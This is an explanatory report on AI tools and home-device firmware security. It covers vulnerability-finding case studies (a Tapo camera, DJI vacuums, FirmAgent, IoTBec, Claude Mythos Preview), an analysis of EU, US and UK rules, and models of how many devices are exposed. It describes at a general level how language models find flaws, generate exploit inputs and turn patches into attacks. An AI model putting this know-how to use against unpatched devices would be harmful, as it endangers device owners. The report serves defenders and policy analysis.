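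Better coding tools will take a long time to make much difference to the devices in people's homes. If manufacturers sell the same number of devices every year and each one lasts ten years, a tenth are replaced annually. If a coding tool stopped making a certain mistake at the start of 2027, then by the end of 2029 the improvement would have helped with only 30% of the devices in use. The other 70% would still run firmware from before the improvement, unless their makers used the new tool to find and fix mistakes in old code and the fixes reached the owners.

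This delay also limits what today's statistics can show. The routers in the FBI's warning are from 2010 or earlier, so their original firmware predates AI coding tools, as do most of the old flaws in Zscaler's traffic. If AI-written firmware turns out to be less safe than earlier firmware, counts of hijacked devices may not show it until the 2030s, when the products now on sale have lost their support.

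## AI tools that search existing firmware for flaws

Firmware written years ago still contains undiscovered flaws. Language models can now help people find flaws in code written by humans or AI. This helps manufacturers repair their firmware, but it also helps criminals, who can exploit a flaw for as long as devices stay unpatched.

Outsiders usually have only the firmware image, which contains machine code instead of the C that the engineers wrote. A decompiler turns the machine code back into something like C, but most of the original names are missing, and working out what each function does is slow. Language models can do much of this work.

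### The Tapo C200 camera

The TP-Link Tapo C200 is a security camera that costs less than €20. In 2025, a researcher who writes as evilsocket examined its firmware as a weekend project, partly to see how much AI models would help. As evilsocket's *TP-Link Tapo C200* explains, other people had already found flaws in the camera, so there was little reason to expect many more.

The AI models searched for earlier research, located the programs that handle network messages, explained what functions did and gave variables meaningful names. After a few rounds, the decompiled code read "almost like the original source."

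Two of the flaws let someone crash the camera without a password. One was a parser that put no limit on the data it accepted, and the other was an integer overflow in the web server. A third let anyone who could reach the camera change its Wi-Fi settings, so a person nearby could move it to their own network and intercept the video. All three received CVE numbers. The camera also disclosed the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks, which can reveal its location, and every unit contained the same private encryption key. About 25,000 of the cameras were directly exposed to the internet.

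The project does not show how much time AI saved, because evilsocket did not repeat the work without it. As an experienced researcher, evilsocket could have done some of the steps delegated to AI by hand, and earlier researchers had already worked out how to decrypt TP-Link's firmware.

Fixing the flaws took much longer than finding them. TP-Link received the report on 22 July 2025 and later promised a fix by the end of November, but missed that date and another in December. On 19 December, 150 days after the report, evilsocket published the findings with working demonstrations. TP-Link issued its advisory the next day.

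TP-Link assigns CVE numbers for flaws in its own products and advertises that it has fewer CVEs than its competitors, which evilsocket calls a conflict of interest. A low count can also mean that few people have looked for flaws. TP-Link's routers and cameras did well in tests by Tay and colleagues, but those tests used published attacks, which cannot reveal undiscovered flaws.

### The owner who could reach 7,000 vacuums

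In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then connected to them with his vacuum's access token. The servers did not limit the token to his device, so about 7,000 vacuums responded.

A reporter from The Verge watched Azdoufal's program list 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes, according to the account reprinted in Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*. Azdoufal also produced an accurate floor plan of the home of the reporter's colleague, using only the serial number of the colleague's vacuum. He could have reached live cameras and microphones too, before DJI restricted that access.

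The flaw was in DJI's servers, not in the vacuum's firmware, so DJI could fix it for everyone at once. The first update, on 8 February, missed some of the servers, and DJI released a second on 10 February. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* states that the company had found the flaw itself in late January, but Azdoufal doubts this. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI later paid him $30,000.

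*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) argues that AI coding tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. Azdoufal's case only partly supports this. He is not a security professional, but he writes software, and TechRadar describes the security he got past as "rather basic". He might have found the flaw without AI, given enough time. AI probably mattered more because it made a hobby project easy enough to attempt, and the project exposed a flaw he wasn't looking for.

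### FirmAgent's search of 14 firmware images

*FirmAgent* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS security conference, February 2026) tested a more systematic search on 14 firmware images from seven brands, including Netgear, D-Link and Asus.

The system combines two older methods, fuzzing and static analysis. On six of the images, fuzzing reached about 90% of the places where outside data enters the program, but only 25% of the risky operations, such as running a system command. Some of these operations run only when the router has a particular setting, which random inputs rarely match. Static analysis can follow the paths that fuzzing misses, but it often misjudges which functions receive outside data. Only 22% of the functions that HermeScan, a leading static analysis tool, selected as likely entry points actually were entry points.

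FirmAgent runs one of the device's network services in an emulator and fuzzes it for an hour to find the true entry points. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, then reads the decompiled code and traces incoming data from those points to any risky operation. The model also has to recognise checks along the way. If a program accepts only digits in a field, for example, an attacker cannot use that field to inject a command. A second AI agent then writes an input meant to trigger the flaw.

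Ji and colleagues compared the results with those of four other tools:

| Tool | Alerts or crashes | Real flaws | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| FirmAgent | 200 | 182 | 18 |
| HermeScan | 215 | 71 | 144 |
| EmTaint | 27 | 10 | 17 |
| Greenhouse | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Hy-FirmFuzz | 13 | 13 | 0 |

FirmAgent found 182 flaws, of which 137 were buffer overflows and 45 were command injections. Of these, 140 were previously unknown, and 17 had received CVE numbers by the time of the paper. On real devices, 167 of the generated inputs worked without changes and the other 15 needed small corrections. All 18 false alarms were reports of buffer overflows in which the model was wrong about whether the input could exceed the available space.

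The language model accounts for most of the improvement. When Ji and colleagues kept FirmAgent's entry points from fuzzing but replaced its language model with HermeScan's conventional analysis, the system found 71 flaws instead of 182. FirmAgent also produced only one false alarm for every ten real flaws, while HermeScan produced two for every real flaw. This difference matters to a small security team.

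The average of 13 flaws per image is not a reliable estimate for routers now on sale, because the team chose firmware that would run in the emulator, and newer versions often do not. Some of the products are also old, including a version of D-Link's DIR-825. FirmAgent's 91% precision means that 91% of its alerts were real flaws. The share of all flaws that it finds is unknown because nobody knows how many the images contain.

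DeepSeek-R1 was released in January 2025, and anyone can download it, so both manufacturers and criminals could have run a search like this well before the most capable models of 2026 appeared.

### Finding a known flaw in related products

*IoTBec*, by Yang, Guo and colleagues, also presented at NDSS in 2026, describes a system that looks for flaws in devices without needing a copy of their firmware. A language model reads published vulnerability reports and extracts the type of flaw and the function it affects. The system then looks for the same function in the settings pages of related devices, and a language model writes inputs to test it.

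IoTBec found 183 flaws in devices from five brands, and 53 of them were new discoveries with their own CVE numbers. It raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the recurring flaws. The paper also describes a flaw in one Tenda router's parental controls that exists in at least 18 of the brand's products.

Tay and colleagues had already shown that manufacturers' notices often omit vulnerable models. IoTBec makes these models easier to find, both for manufacturers checking their product ranges and for attackers. But Yang and colleagues assume that the tester can log in to the device, so an attacker would often need the password first.

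### Claude Mythos Preview and the general rise in ability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave access only to selected technology and security companies because it was worried about the model's ability to find and exploit flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, these companies were to use the model to secure important software before similar models became widely available.

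*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of the model. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of flaws that it rated high or critical, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Human experts reviewed 198 of its reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

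Most of the targets were open-source, but the model could also reconstruct plausible source code from compiled programs and search that. It found firmware flaws this way that let the researchers take full control of smartphones. Anthropic did not say how many flaws it found or in which phones, because the makers had not yet fixed them. A modern phone is also very different from a cheap camera, so the result shows that the method can work on device firmware, but not how often it does.

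The largest improvement was in turning flaws into working attacks. In a test on known Firefox flaws, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, while Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. This improvement matters for findings like those in the Tapo camera, where evilsocket found crashes but did not try to develop most of them into a takeover.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review from June, supports Anthropic's account of the model's ability to exploit flaws. It combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 large organisations published 3.6 times as many serious vulnerabilities as in a typical month of 2025, but Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Earlier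 models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding.

Epoch AI also cites curl, a widely used data-transfer program that developers had already checked with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Most router firmware has had far less scrutiny than curl, so even an ordinary model may find many flaws, as FirmAgent did using DeepSeek-R1.

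The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. Nobody was defending that network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. These tests measure attacks on company networks, so they are only indirect evidence about firmware.

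How quickly AI tools improve matters for devices that stay in use for ten years. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of security task leading models can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, the length grows almost sixfold in a year. A camera that passes an AI search before release could face much more capable searches while it is still on sale.

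### How much of this applies to firmware

Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as the Linux kernel and popular web frameworks. Mythos is probably weakest on industrial controllers, medical devices and older embedded systems. A skilled attacker who knows such a system could still use the model to search it for flaws faster.

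The results from FirmAgent suggest that obscure programs are less of an obstacle in home routers, because their web servers contain familiar kinds of mistake. Obscurity may be more of an obstacle in an electricity meter with an unusual chip and no operating system that a model would recognise, but neither FirmAgent nor IoTBec tested anything like that.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, includes tasks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top category. Both did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels are rough. The figures combine software and hardware, so they don't show how much better the newer model is at firmware alone.

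### What manufacturers can gain

A manufacturer can search its firmware before anyone outside the company has a copy. It also has the source code and test boards, so it doesn't need a decompiler or an imperfect emulator. It can fix any flaw it finds at this stage without sending customers an update.

Such a search can be affordable. Carlini and colleagues ran theirs on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000. A camera maker that spent the same amount and sold 200,000 units would spend at most ten cents per camera. A white-label supplier could search once for all its brands. A small brand that buys finished cameras, however, may have neither the source code nor anyone to read the results.

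AI can probably also speed up repairs. In laboratory experiments, models have fixed flaws in code they had just written, but none of the studies cited here measured this for firmware already on sale. Writing the fix is only part of the work. When Anthropic published its results, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found, partly because people were still checking the reports before sending them out.

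Glasswing gave early access mainly to large software vendors. When those vendors fix the Linux kernel, router makers benefit only if they merge the fixes into their own firmware. The head start from early access may also be short. AISI found that the lag between the leading models and those anyone can download had fallen below the six to ten months it measured in 2025, but cautioned that this might not hold for the jump made by Mythos Preview.

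### What a fix gives away

Carlini and colleagues call a patch "a roadmap to the bug" because an attacker can compare the old code with the new and see what changed. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux kernel flaws, most of which already had fixes. The model selected 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half.

Those attacks work only for someone who can already run a program on the machine, so they would not by themselves let a stranger into a router. The model also found kernel flaws that outsiders could trigger over a network, but the kernel's other defences stopped it from exploiting them. Cheap devices may be easier targets. The Wansview camera, for example, lacked three standard protections against memory errors.

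Faster attacks do the most harm to devices that get updates, but slowly. Suppose a router receives a fix 30 days after its release. If attackers need 21 days to turn the fix into an attack, the router is exposed for nine days. If AI cuts that time to one day, the router is exposed for 29 days. Those 20 extra days make little difference to a router that never gets updates and stays in use for years.

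Keeping fixes quiet would not solve this. Attackers can still compare firmware versions, and other companies that use the same code may never learn that they need to update, as happened with Broadcom's WPS code.

### Who benefits

A simple model shows why the length of support matters. Suppose defenders find a given flaw at a rate of *d* per year and attackers at a rate of *a*. The chance that nobody has found it after *t* years is e^(−(a + d)t). If someone has found it, the chance that defenders were first is d/(a + d).

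Suppose *d* is 0.10, *a* is 0.05, support lasts three years, and people keep the device for eight. These numbers are invented, and the table assumes that every fix reaches the device.

| Situation | Defenders first, during support | Attackers first, during support | Found after support ends | Never found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 24% | 12% | 34% | 30% |
| AI triples both rates | 49% | 25% | 23% | 3% |
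| AI triples only the defenders' rate | 56% | 9% | 29% | 6% |

If AI helps both sides equally, defenders find twice as many flaws in time, but so do attackers. The total for the two harmful outcomes, in the middle columns, rises only from 46% to 48%, because far fewer flaws stay hidden for the life of the device. If only defenders speed up, the total falls to 38%. Support for all eight years would raise the first figure in the second row from 49% to 65%. It would also give the maker a chance to repair flaws that attackers are already using.

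The table leaves out searches before release, which let makers fix flaws before attackers can look for them. With those included, owners of supported devices should benefit from AI overall, as long as the maker searches seriously and updates install automatically. Where owners have to install updates by hand, the benefit is much less certain, because attackers may be able to learn of a flaw from its fix and exploit it before most owners install the update.

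Unsupported devices are worse off. If a device has lost support and stays in use for five more years, the same invented rates give a 53% chance that someone finds a given flaw in that time, or 89% if AI triples both rates. A well-meaning researcher who finds the flaw can warn owners to replace the device, but publishing the details also helps attackers.

AI search tools add the most danger for obscure old products that nobody had thought worth examining by hand. Many unsupported routers already have flaws with public attack code, so another discovery adds little to the risk. None of the cases described here involved criminals using AI to find a new firmware flaw, but FirmAgent needed only an hour of fuzzing per image and a model that anyone can download.

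## The EU Cyber Resilience Act and the US router rules

Makers of networked devices have mostly been free to decide how long to support a device and which flaws to fix. The EU Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, is taking away much of that freedom by regulating how companies build and maintain their devices. Its first duties for makers took effect in September 2026. The US router rules instead concern where a device is made. In March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of home router made abroad.

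### What the EU Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to hardware and software sold in the EU that people can be expected to connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or a network. It covers routers, cameras and the sensor from the earlier example, wherever their makers are based. It also covers cloud services that a product needs in order to work, if the maker is responsible for their design, so the flaw in the servers behind DJI's vacuums would fall under the Act. Medical devices and cars are among the exceptions, because other EU laws cover them.

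The Act places most duties on the manufacturer, which it defines as the company that sells the product under its own name, even if another company designed and built it. A small brand that buys white-label cameras and adds its logo is therefore responsible for firmware whose source code it may never have seen.

Volunteers who contribute to open-source projects have no such duties for software that is not their responsibility, but a router maker that builds its firmware on the Linux kernel or OpenWrt is responsible for the whole product, including the open-source code.

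### Design duties that affect firmware

A maker first assesses the risks of its product and records which of the Act's security requirements apply. These matter most for firmware:

- **Known flaws.** The product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market. The old web server in the Wansview camera would have failed this test. A flaw that nobody has found yet does not break this rule.
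- **Default settings.** The product must be secure as it comes out of the box, and the owner must be able to reset it to that state.
- **Updates.** The maker must be able to fix vulnerabilities through updates, which are free and, where this suits the product, install automatically unless the owner turns them off.
- **Limits on damage.** The maker has to keep the number of ways into the device small and use techniques that make flaws harder to exploit, such as the standard protections missing from the Wansview camera.
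- **A list of components.** The maker has to keep a machine-readable list of the software in the product, known as a software bill of materials. It does not have to publish the list.
- **Testing.** The maker must test and review the product's security regularly, not just before launch.

The list of components only has to cover "top-level dependencies", the parts that the maker's own software uses directly. A brand might record its supplier's firmware as one item and so leave out an old web server inside it. The list also provides little information about AI-written code. If a model reproduces a flawed parser from its training data, the parser will look like the maker's own work and will not be listed as a component.

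### How long support has to last

The maker sets the support period, but the Act requires it to reflect how long people can be expected to use the product. Support must last at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter, in which case it must last for that shorter time. The Act's introductory text names routers, modems and switches as products that people often use for more than five years and that need longer support. A maker that expects owners to keep a router for eight years should therefore support it for eight years.

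Household electronics typically get two to four years of support, according to Bitdefender, so even the five-year minimum would be a clear improvement. In the earlier model, defenders and attackers race to find flaws, and AI triples the speed of both. Extending support from three years to five in that model raises the share of flaws that defenders find in time from 49% to 60% and lowers the share found after support ends from 23% to 8%. The model's rates are invented, but the results suggest that the first two extra years could bring much of the benefit.

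Makers will have some room to choose short support periods. They may consider how long competitors support similar products and how long suppliers support the main components, so a camera maker could cite a chip maker's short support for its SDK. It still could not go below five years for a camera that people use for longer than that. If makers choose periods that are too short, the European Commission can set a higher minimum for a type of product.

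Before they pay, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must also remain available for at least ten years after its release, which helps someone who resets an old router bring it up to date.

### Which duties reach devices already sold

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. Its design and support duties begin on 11 December 2027 and do not apply to units that makers put on the EU market before that date, unless the maker substantially modifies them afterwards.

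The reporting duties do apply to older units. If criminals exploit a flaw in a router from 2014, its maker has to notify the authorities and the affected users once it knows. The Act does not require the maker to write a fix, or to watch for attacks on products from before December 2027, so a company that does not watch for them will have little to report.

A security fix does not normally count as a substantial modification, so patching an old camera should not bring it under the full Act. A new feature can count if it changes the product's purpose or raises its risk. Makers may respond by adding fewer features to old products, which would also mean less new code that could contain flaws.

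### An exploited flaw in an AI-written parser

Imagine a German company starts selling a baby monitor under its own name in February 2028. An AI coding tool wrote the parser for incoming messages without a length check, and nobody noticed. At 9 a.m. on Monday 14 May 2029, an internet provider sends the company evidence that criminals are taking over the cameras. The reporting deadlines below follow the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting obligations, and the other steps come from the Act.

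1. **Before the launch,** the company assesses the risks, tests the camera and prepares the technical documentation. It then declares that the camera meets the requirements and adds the CE mark, which products need for sale in the EU. The Act classes baby monitors, security cameras and routers as "important" products, so the company can carry out this assessment alone only if it fully applies recognised standards or an accepted equivalent. Otherwise an outside body has to be involved.
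2. **By 9 a.m. on Tuesday,** 24 hours after learning of the attacks, it sends an early warning through a single online platform. The warning goes to the German incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
3. **By 9 a.m. on Thursday,** after 72 hours, it sends a fuller notification that identifies the product, outlines the flaw and the attack, and explains what owners can do.
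4. **In the meantime,** it informs the owners. If it takes too long, the response team can inform them instead.
5. **Without delay,** it fixes the parser and distributes the update free of charge. Once the update is out, it publishes a description of the flaw.
6. **Within 14 days of a fix,** it submits a final report on the flaw, the update and anything it knows about the attackers. If the update is ready on 1 June, the report is due by 15 June.

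If the parser came from a supplier, the company must also report the flaw to that supplier and share any fix it has written. This rule targets silent repairs like those some brands made to Realtek's code.

If the company had sold the same camera in December 2026, it would still have to report the attacks and warn the owners, but the Act would not require it to repair the camera. The final report becomes due only once a fix or other protective measure exists, so the company might never have to file one.

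The 24-hour reporting deadline starts running only when the maker knows of a real attack. A researcher's private report of the same flaw would not start it, although the maker would still have to fix the flaw if the product is supported. An attack on the maker itself can also start it. The Act gives the example of an intruder who puts malicious code into the security update channel, which is essentially what XLab's source described at Totolink.

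A company that breaks the Act's main duties can be fined up to €15 million, or up to 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €600 million. An exploited flaw does not automatically lead to a fine, because the Act requires only a level of security appropriate to the risk.

### Who is responsible for AI-written code

The Act treats AI-written code like any other code. It describes its requirements as technology-neutral, and its provisions on AI concern products that are themselves high-risk AI systems, not ordinary products whose developers used an AI tool. The German company is responsible for the parser whether an employee, a contractor or a model wrote it. A contract with the AI company might let the German company recover some money, but would not change its duties to the authorities or owners.

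The Act's rules on suppliers do not fit AI-written code well. Makers must take care when they include other companies' components, and the Act suggests looking for a CE mark, checking the history of security updates, searching vulnerability databases, or carrying out extra tests. A parser newly written by a model has no mark, update history or database entry, so only the tests would help. This holds whether the parser legally counts as a supplier's component or, as seems more natural, as the maker's own code.

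These duties do not require a person to read every line, but a maker must keep its development records, risk assessment and test reports for at least ten years and give them to the authorities on request. A company that shipped thousands of lines without a full review would have to rely on those records. Reports showing that the camera streams video properly would be poor evidence of its security. Fuzzing results for the parser, static analysis reports and tests with altered firmware images would be much more convincing. No court has decided how much testing is enough, because these duties do not apply until December 2027.

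Separate EU rules on defective products make manufacturers liable for damage caused by an unsafe product even if they were not at fault, and a lack of security updates can make a product unsafe. Choosing a reputable AI tool would therefore do little to protect a manufacturer from liability.

The Act does not require makers to record which code an AI tool wrote or to mention it in their reports to the authorities. Europe will gradually collect much better information about exploited flaws in devices, but that information alone will not show whether AI tools introduced them.

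### The US listing of foreign-made routers

Most electronic devices need authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the United States. Equipment on the FCC's Covered List cannot be authorised because the government considers it an unacceptable risk to national security. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list, which used to name particular suppliers, now covers entire categories of foreign products. The FCC added consumer routers on 23 March 2026.

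According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), the government's reasons for the router rules included attacks on American infrastructure by the hacking groups Volt Typhoon, Flax Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, which the United States links to China. A router generally counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of its cost, although the definition treats off-the-shelf products separately. A router that an American company designs in California and has assembled in Vietnam is therefore foreign. No company sells a consumer Wi-Fi router made entirely in the United States (Hively, *There isn't a single consumer Wi-Fi router that is 100% American-made*, 2026).

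The listing affects only new models. *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers Made Outside the United States*, by Duffy, Slack and colleagues, explains that shops can keep selling models the FCC has already authorised and that owners can keep using theirs. Makers can apply for an exemption. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that exemptions last up to 18 months and that applicants must disclose their ownership and supply chain and present a plan to start or expand production in the United States.

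Large brands have been getting these exemptions. Netgear received one, and in September ASUS received one that lasts until 6 March 2028 (Oberoi, 2026, *Another big name gets the green light to keep selling foreign-made routers*). TP-Link had none at that point. Zyxel and EnGenius received conditional exemptions for particular products (Telecompaper, *FCC awards conditional exemptions to Zyxel and EnGenius consumer routers*). The FCC also allowed members of two internet provider associations to modify foreign-made routers for one year (Telecompaper, *FCC issues Covered List waiver for ISP-modified internet routers*). AT&T had already received similar permission (Law360, *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year*).

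### Updates to routers already in American homes

Without a waiver, the listing would have stopped security updates for millions of working routers. In October 2025 the FCC had changed its rules to bar makers from modifying authorised equipment once it was on the Covered List, and a firmware update counts as a modification. The FCC therefore issued a waiver lasting until 1 March 2027 on the day it listed the routers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* (2026) warned that makers would not be allowed to update routers without an exemption after that date unless the FCC extended the waiver.

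Industry groups objected, and in May the FCC extended the cutoff for software updates. According to CE Pro's *FCC Extends Software Update Cutoff on Foreign-Made Routers Until 2029* (2026), its main reason was the danger of unsupported hardware. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Extension and Expansion of Waiver* (2026) allows updates that reduce harm to consumers, including security patches and changes that keep a router compatible with other software, until at least 1 January 2029. It also covers some larger software changes for which makers must submit test results. The office that issued the waiver plans to recommend a permanent rule.

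The waiver allows makers to fix their routers but does not require them to. It could also conflict with European law. Suppose a company sells the same router in the EU and the US, with an American authorisation from before the listing, and puts its last European units on the market in January 2028. The EU will require fixes for those units until at least January 2033. From January 2029, the company might not be allowed to install the same fixes on the American units, unless the FCC extends the waiver, makes it permanent or exempts the router.

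### Does it matter where a router comes from?

A factory's location is a poor guide to the quality of the firmware. A router assembled in Texas has the same flaws as one assembled in Vietnam if both use the same chip and SDK. Broadcom, the source of the WPSplinter flaw, is an American company. Netgear is also American. It left most of the models affected by its 2017 flaw unpatched and now has an exemption.

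The exemptions do not follow the available test results either. TP-Link did much better than ASUS in Tay and colleagues' tests, yet ASUS has an exemption and TP-Link had none in September. Those tests do not settle whose firmware is safer. The conditions DLA Piper lists concern ownership, supply chains and factories, not tests of the code.

In one of the attacks behind the listing, Volt Typhoon used a network of hijacked routers. The US Justice Department reported in January 2024 that most of them were Cisco and Netgear models that had reached end of life, which points to lapsed support as a cause. Longer support or earlier replacement would have dealt with those routers more directly than a ban on new foreign ones.

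Origin matters more for deliberate sabotage. A government with power over a router company could demand its signing key or order it to send out a malicious update, and well-written firmware would not prevent this. Regulators therefore have a legitimate reason to care who controls a supplier, and the EU Act also lets authorities consider such risks. The place of manufacture is still an imprecise guide, because the people who control the key and the update server may be in a different country from the factory. The ownership disclosures in the exemption process address this risk better than the 65% rule.

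### The UK's shorter law

Britain's product security law, part of the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. Its main requirements are that makers must not give every unit the same default password, must publish a contact for reporting vulnerabilities, and must state how long they will provide security updates.

The password rule addresses the weakness the original Mirai exploited. It would also forbid a maker from giving every camera the same password suggested by an AI tool. But a maker can promise a very short support period and still comply, and a parser without a length check would break none of the three requirements.

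| | EU Act | UK law | US router listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Secure design and maintenance | Passwords, contact point, stated support | Place of production |
| Minimum support | Five years, less only for short-lived products | None | None |
| Devices sold before the rules | Makers must report attacks | No new duties | Makers may send updates until at least 2029 |
| AI-written code | Same as other code | Same as other code | Same as other code |

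### Cost and small firms

Companies complain about the number of EU digital laws, which *Cybersecurity Simplification Strategy* calls an increasingly controversial issue. Support can be a heavy expense for a cheap product. Suppose five years of engineers, test boards and servers cost €1 million. A supplier that sells 200,000 cameras through several brands would pay €5 per camera, while a brand that sells 20,000 cameras of its own design would pay €50 per camera, more than twice the price of a Tapo C200. The Act favours companies with few models and large sales because they can spread the expense of supporting each model over more units.

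Some cheap cameras will probably become more expensive or disappear from the European market. That is a loss for buyers, but these cameras are cheap partly because other people pay for the damage they cause. When Aisuru's operators used hijacked home devices to attack TCPShield, neither the makers nor most of the owners paid for the extra network capacity.

Small firms get only modest relief. Authorities can fine them for missing the 72-hour deadline but not the 24-hour one. Outside bodies must consider small firms' needs when setting fees. Small firms have the same design and support duties as large companies.

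Makers also had little time to prepare for reporting. The European Commission published its guidance on 27 July 2026, about six weeks before the duties began, according to TechInformed's *Manufacturers face 24-hour EU cyber reporting deadline from September*. Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes the guidance as non-binding and more than 80 pages long, which is a lot for a small company to work through. Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* notes that it clarifies when a maker is "aware" of an attack, which starts the reporting clock. The Cybersecurity Coalition's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* welcomes the final version, partly because it reduces the risk that routine security fixes will create disproportionate paperwork.

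The reporting platform will hold details of flaws that makers have not yet fixed, so an attacker who broke into it could use them against devices across Europe. The Act limits this risk by requiring strict confidentiality and letting national teams delay sharing a report in exceptional cases. Makers' first reports also need to contain only general information, so they should be of limited use to an attacker.

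### Enforcement against importers

The Act may not reach the cheapest cameras. If the maker is outside the EU, an importer has to check that the maker has assessed the product, prepared the documents and added the CE mark. But importers will usually check paperwork, not firmware, and a careless maker can put a CE mark on a camera full of flaws. An online marketplace that only connects a foreign seller with a European buyer does not count as an importer, though the Act expects marketplaces to cooperate with the authorities.

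Under the Cyber Resilience Act, importers can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of turnover, and they must correct, withdraw or recall a product that they know breaks the rules. An importer that sells a product under its own brand takes on all of the manufacturer's duties. Consumer groups will also be able to bring joint legal actions. These measures should work fairly well against companies with offices and assets in Europe, but a seller that exists only as a marketplace account can avoid them by closing it and opening another.

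### Devices that outlive their support

Even a maker that follows every rule will leave some devices unsupported. If it expects a camera to last five years and the owner keeps it for ten, the duty to fix flaws ends after five. Where the product allows it, the maker must display a notice when support ends, which may persuade some owners to replace the camera. In the Japanese study of risky devices, owners often acted on that kind of message.

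The Act also encourages, but does not require, makers to consider releasing the source code at that point, to the public or to another company willing to continue the work. The code would be of little use for a camera that accepts only firmware signed with the original maker's key, unless the maker provides a safe way to install other firmware.

The Act requires a maker that is going out of business to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers before it closes. It does not require the maker to set aside money for future fixes or to hand its signing key and update server to anyone else. A small camera brand's promise of five years of security updates therefore depends on the brand staying solvent.

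## Estimating how many devices are exposed

Nobody has counted the devices in which AI-written code introduced or prevented a serious flaw. A simple calculation can still show which unknowns matter most. Call a device exposed if attackers can contact it over a network, its firmware has a serious flaw, and it has not received a fix. Then

exposed devices = devices in use × reachable share × unpatched share × flaw chance.

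The reachable share is the fraction of devices whose vulnerable service an attacker can contact. The flaw chance is the probability that a product's firmware has a serious flaw. To isolate the effect of AI, compare each product that contains AI-written code with the same product as people alone would have written it:

AI's added effect on the number of exposed devices can be estimated in two steps. The first is to multiply the number of devices in use by the share that run AI-written code, the share of those that are reachable, and the share of those reachable devices that are unpatched. The second is to multiply the result by the chance that AI-written code has a flaw minus the chance that human-written code does.

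### A worked example

All six inputs here are illustrative.

| Input | Illustrative value |
|---|---|
| Devices in use | 10 million |
| Share with AI-written code | 50% |
| Reachable share | 10% |
| Unpatched share | 60% |
| Flaw chance with AI-written code | 35% |
| Flaw chance without it | 30% |

Attackers can reach one million of the devices, and 600,000 of those are unpatched. Half of the unpatched devices contain AI-written code, and 35% of that half, or 105,000, have a serious flaw. Of the other half, 30%, or 90,000, do, so 195,000 devices are exposed in total. If people had written all the firmware, the total would have been 180,000. AI-written code therefore adds 15,000 exposed devices, about 8% of the 195,000.

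Halving the share of devices that are unpatched would reduce the number of exposed devices by 97,500, more than six times the number that AI-generated firmware adds. For AI-generated firmware to add that many, it would have to be 32.5 percentage points more likely to contain a flaw than other firmware, instead of five.

Even a five-point difference in how many devices have a serious flaw can reflect a much larger difference between AI-written and human-written code, because AI usually writes only part of the firmware. Suppose a cheap router consists mostly of borrowed code, such as the chip maker's SDK, and that code alone gives it a 25% chance of a serious flaw. If people write the rest, a 6.7% chance of a flaw in their code brings the total to 30%, since 1 − 0.75 × 0.933 = 0.30. If AI writes the rest, its code must have a 13.3% chance of a flaw, twice as high, to bring the total to 35%.

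### When AI reduces the total, and when it adds more

If AI-written code is the safer of the two, AI's added effect is negative. With a flaw chance of 25% instead of 35%, it is

10,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × (0.25 − 0.30) = −15,000,

and the total falls to 165,000. The tests of AI-written code do not settle which sign is right for firmware.

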